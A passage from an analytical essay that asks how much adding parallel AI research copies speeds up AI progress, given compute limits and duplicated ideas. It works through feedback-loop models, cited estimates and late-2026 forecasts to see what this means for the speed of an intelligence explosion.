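Each agent in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system had its own chip, so their curves show the effect of adding agents and chips together. A company that adds copies without adding chips should expect less progress from each one. Most of Forethought's interviewees said the main limit on progress was how long experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously.

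The limit is tighter for large experiments than for small ones. Much of the work in a small experiment is writing its code, which copies could do quickly. Researchers usually fix bugs at small scale before starting a large run, so better programming would save little during the large run itself. Some work, such as improving prompts and fine-tuning models for particular uses, needs little compute at any stage. So λ should be highest for experiments that need little compute, and extra copies will tend to do more of those.

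Suppose a company has 2,000 copies, each with one proposal, and enough compute for 20 large training runs a month. It can test one proposal in a hundred that month. Ten times as many copies would not allow any more runs, so they could help only by giving the company better proposals to choose from.

How much that helps depends on how well the company can recognise a good proposal. Suppose the value of proposals follows a normal distribution and a panel's ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with their true value, the highest that Bao and colleagues found between AI judges and human experts on any quality. The top-rated proposal out of 100 would then be about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and the top-rated out of 1,000 about 1.1. With perfect judgement, the top proposal out of 100 would be 2.5 standard deviations above average, so at this point the company would gain far more from better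 judgement than from more copies.

Scarce runs also push a company towards extending methods that already work. Twenty runs a month cannot test 2,000 directions, or even 200, and each failure uses up a twentieth of the supply. A panel can examine the record of an existing method, whereas a new direction usually has none. A careful panel could therefore give most of the runs to extensions, however varied the proposals were.

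Screening ideas with small experiments would help, but one of Forethought's interviewees warned that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that required every idea to succeed on a small model first would reject such techniques without testing them at large scale.

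The interviewees disagreed about how much progress would come from choosing experiments better. One thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so copies that picked more of them would make much better use of the same compute. The second view gives a company more reason to add copies, but only if the copies choose experiments better than people do now.

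Changing how the copies are grouped cannot add compute, but it can reserve some for a particular purpose. For example, the company could set aside four of the 20 runs for directions it has never tried. This would probably slow progress on the current approach, because those runs would otherwise go to safer improvements.

### An experiment to measure the exponent

Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how parallelizable AI research is. He proposes testing this directly by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, then measuring how much progress each population makes. Researchers could see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then improve the software that organises the agents and see how much that size changes.

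The suggested problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. People already compete to train it to a set standard in the shortest time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, used a restricted version of the competition as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the groundwork therefore exists already.

Trammell wants the experiment to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. A fixed time limit only partly achieves this, because larger populations will make more progress and face harder problems. Researchers could also record how long each population takes to reach the same training speed. Every population would then have made the same progress, so any difference in time would be due to the number of agents.

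The experimenters would also have to decide how to allocate compute. If every agent comes with its own chips, the experiment measures the returns to expanding a whole laboratory. If all the populations share the same chips, it measures the returns to adding copies alone, which is the figure a company with a fixed supply of chips needs.

Wang and colleagues ran part of such a test with up to 100 agents, but did too few runs to show where returns begin to fall. A fuller version could run each population both as one connected group and as many separate ones, and log which directions each agent tries. That would show how much of the loss comes from duplicated ideas, which a company can reduce, and how much would remain under any arrangement. NanoGPT may not reveal much about new directions, because years of public attempts have made the best-known improvements easy for any copy to find. Repeating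 the test on a problem with few published solutions would show whether λ is different when nobody knows which approach will work.

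## What this implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does most AI research. Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually rely on a software feedback loop, in which better AI software produces more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further. If copies duplicate one another's work, adding more of them speeds up the loop less, though researchers that think faster or better could still speed it up.

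### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with a toy model. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half with each doubling, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months.

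The toy model assumes that two researchers write useful papers twice as fast as one, which is untrue if they duplicate each other's work. Let A be software quality and C a fixed amount of compute, so that the number of copies a company can run is proportional to A·C. If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto (A \cdot C)^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Since C is constant, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of A takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

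Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and the eleventh takes a month and a half. If duplication lowers λ to 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last, and the eleventh takes six months. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 22 months with λ at 0.6 and 42 months with λ at 0.4.

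The difference is harder to see early on. After a year, software is about 23 times as good with the higher λ and 12 times as good with the lower one, and noisy measurements might not show which company's progress was accelerating. But a lower λ would also reduce the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a similar equation but separate thinking from compute for experiments. If L is the amount of thinking, the research input is proportional to $L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$, where α is the relative importance of thinking. Progress then accelerates only if

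$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta} > 1$$

Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. They consider any r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Even if r starts above 1, it falls as software approaches its ultimate limits, which they put 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated researchers.

They use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies per researcher, each 30 times as fast as a person. By this equation, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they make it 15 times as fast. After considering surveys and other methods, they chose a more cautious median estimate of 8 times. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than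 ten.

Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. If it were 0.4 and nothing else changed, the 15-fold speedup would fall to 11 and r would fall to 0.8, so progress would slow after the initial jump.

Progress could still be fast. If software has recently doubled every three months, an eightfold speedup would cut the first doubling to 11 days. With r at 0.8 and no other limits, software would double about 22 times in the first year, which would take more than five years at the recent pace. With r at 1.2, the same calculation gives infinite progress in 11 months, so the limits on software would determine how far it went.

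Davidson and Houlden, however, estimate r directly from human research instead of calculating it from λ. They start with image recognition, where each doubling of research effort came with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. That figure already reflects duplication among human researchers. If human λ is really 0.4, then β must be about 0.17 to produce the same r of 1.2, and the forecast of acceleration still holds.

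If copies duplicate more work than people do, r would be lower. Davidson and Houlden adjust the 1.4 upwards for better capabilities and for improvements after the main training run, then downwards for fixed compute and for returns that worsen over time. They don't adjust for copies having less varied ideas than people. Evidence that copies cluster around the same research ideas suggests they should, although copies also coordinate more easily than people, which would raise λ.

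### The slow-corporations argument

Another way to estimate the speedup is to imagine the reverse change. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
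| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |

The automated company represents 200,000 copies working at 50 times human speed for a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would need at most a tenth of a year to match the slow company's output. If losing speed, numbers and talent slows progress that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast as the normal one.

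The two steps may not be symmetrical. A farmer with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is close to the point where more input hardly helps, since its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept making progress. A commenter objected that the number of experiments near the largest scale has not grown in the same way, and could be the real limit. That objection is hard to dismiss, because some techniques work only in large models.

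Another commenter objected that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely. A respondent replied that the copies would also be 50 times as fast and more capable than most people. Even with an exponent of 0.4, which the respondent called about the most pessimistic in the literature, 50 times as many workers would speed up research about fivefold.

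The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a thousand groups produce 20 distinct insights, the exponent is 0.43, because $1000^{0.43}$ is about 20. The original argument already used an exponent of only 0.3 for the step from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, so the extra workers multiply speed by 3.2. If they contributed nothing, the estimated speedup of 20 would fall only to about six.

This defence assumes that the first 4,000 copies are as useful as 4,000 different people. Greenblatt and Lifland state that they assume the problem of low diversity is solved. If it is not, even those 4,000 copies could pursue fewer directions than the human staff they replaced, and the loss would be larger than the exponent of 0.3 implies.

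### Faster and more capable copies

A copy that thinks 50 times as fast can learn from one result before choosing its next experiment. Fifty copies that start at the same time must choose before any results are in, so they may all pick the same experiment. Extra speed therefore adds thinking without duplicating work, which is why Davidson and Houlden give it nearly twice the effect of extra copies. But it does not shorten the experiments, and a fast copy can spend most of its time waiting for chips.

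More capable copies could also choose better experiments. Trammell expects AI researchers' judgement to improve much faster than people's can. He also points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to start competing companies. Some economic models suggest that keeping researchers from leaving in this way would help progress a great deal. Neither advantage depends on the copies having different ideas.

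In forecasts, these gains are easy to confuse with gains from adding copies. Davidson and Houlden measure any improvement in capability by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, so a "doubling" in their model may involve no additional copies. A low λ for identical copies would then affect only part of the loop, and reducing λ to 0.4 everywhere would overstate the slowdown. But if most of the gains came from additional copies, an exponent based on human teams could greatly overstate what the next million copies would add.

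### Three cases with a ceiling

Trammell replaces the constant λ with a ceiling set by current "parallelization technology", and describes three possible outcomes once AI research is automatic:

1. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling makes no difference, and the usual models' predictions of an explosion still hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
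3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version of Trammell's idea fits into the equation for the feedback loop. Suppose the number of copies a company can use productively grows in proportion to $A^{\theta}$. Once the company can run more copies than it can use productively, the growth rate of software varies with $A^{\theta\lambda-\beta}$. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5.

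| θ | Outcome | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Full explosion | 7% shorter |
| 0.9 | Slower explosion | 3% shorter |
| 0.83 | Faster growth without acceleration | The same |

Below 0.83, progress slows. So if a company falls modestly short in organising its copies, the acceleration could disappear, at least when λ is only slightly above β.

Past data still matter in Trammell's model. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the model predicts no explosion, as earlier models do. If they have improved faster, which earlier models treated as enough for an explosion, forecasters must also know how quickly the ceiling rises. He says this depends partly on the ability to generate plans that do not repeat one another. Methods for giving copies different training or starting points would then count as parallelization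 technology, as would better software for coordinating agents.

### Whether AI progress needs disruptive work

A shortage of new directions would matter less if AI advanced mainly through small improvements. One common measure of past progress is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a total gain of roughly 20,000-fold over about a decade. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, it attributed only about 20% of that gain, or nearly two years' worth of progress, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the estimated gain therefore came from other changes.

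In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and reached a very different division. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and the combined gain from all those they tested separately was less than tenfold. The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments.

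When the results are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch accounts for a 352-fold gain out of a total of 3,360-fold, or 72% on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% comes from the discovery that developers had been training overly large models on too little data. Everything else makes up the remaining 12%.

Large gains are not always disruptive in the sense used for human teams. The correction to model size and training data refined an existing method, and a well-organised group of copies could probably have found it by running enough experiments. The transformer is a better example of a new direction, though it also built on attention, which earlier translation systems used.

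The 72% is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their LSTM experiments, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. They studied only the main training run, included no innovations after 2023 and ran no experiments on data. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements could explain some of that gap.

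Better data may have contributed much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han combined training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. Even the oldest method used a transformer, so these results are consistent with the transformer's importance. Patel and Han also caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that researchers can filter the same internet text only a limited number of times.

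Much of the work on training data is consolidating. Ryan Greenblatt has said that automated researchers could train models on different data and see which performed best. Thousands of similar copies would be well suited to that, so AI progress could accelerate for some time without any disruptive work. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data had driven most earlier gains, but also saw signs that new algorithms were becoming more important again. These included reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

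### When consolidating work runs out

A group that only extends its current approach can lead at first and stall later. Suppose that approach has room for eight more doublings in software quality. One company has all its copies extend it and achieves half of the remaining doublings every six months. Its rival reserves some copies and compute for new directions, so it takes seven months to achieve half of the remaining doublings. At month 18, one of the rival's new directions succeeds and makes room for another eight doublings.

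| Month | Doublings, all copies extending | Doublings, some copies exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why early results can mislead. The company that explores nothing is ahead for a year and a half, so its managers would have reason to think they had organised their copies well. The limit in Davidson and Houlden's model applies to all possible software, so the model leaves out the lower limit that a company might reach by staying with one approach.

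A few successful directions might be enough to prevent the stall. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes accounted for 88% of the progress over 11 years. Once one copy finds such a change, all the others can start extending it immediately, so a company does not need most of its copies to be original. But if automation compressed a decade of progress into a year, the company might need to find two such changes in that year.

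Running more copies helps a company find directions that its model seldom proposes. In the example with two favourite directions, a thousand copies left about a third of the directions untried, but 10,000 would try almost all of them. But 10,000 copies have only about a 1% chance of producing a direction that one copy in a million would propose. To find it, the company would have to change the model, its starting material or the people who guide it. People already supply such directions, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

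The company must also recognise a good research direction. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look only modestly better than the existing one in small experiments, or even worse. A software feedback loop with fixed compute would make such methods harder to recognise, because the company could not keep enlarging its experiments to see how they scale.

Fixed compute could weaken the loop in another way. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that if much of the measured progress came from using ever more compute with a few innovations, existing models overstate researchers' contribution. But he also thinks software has improved about tenfold a year, faster than the threefold figure behind some estimates of r, which makes an explosion more likely. On balance he has become more doubtful of one, though he still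 puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Sceptics and believers disagree about more than parallel work. Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that an explosion is not imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith questions whether AI safety discussions should centre on such an event.

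The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved the other way. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this partly on AI's rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers. That progress is good evidence about work with reliable tests, but weaker evidence about choosing a research direction whose value no test yet measures.

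Economic models can also produce an explosion without relying on software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in several sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more of it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or unlimited growth in a finite time, within six years. More money could buy more chips, which would relieve the shortage of experiments that limits a software-only loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that a lack of training data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

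In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge. Evidence that copies duplicate one another's ideas only slightly favours Erdil's position, because faster and more capable researchers could speed up progress a great deal even if each extra copy added little.
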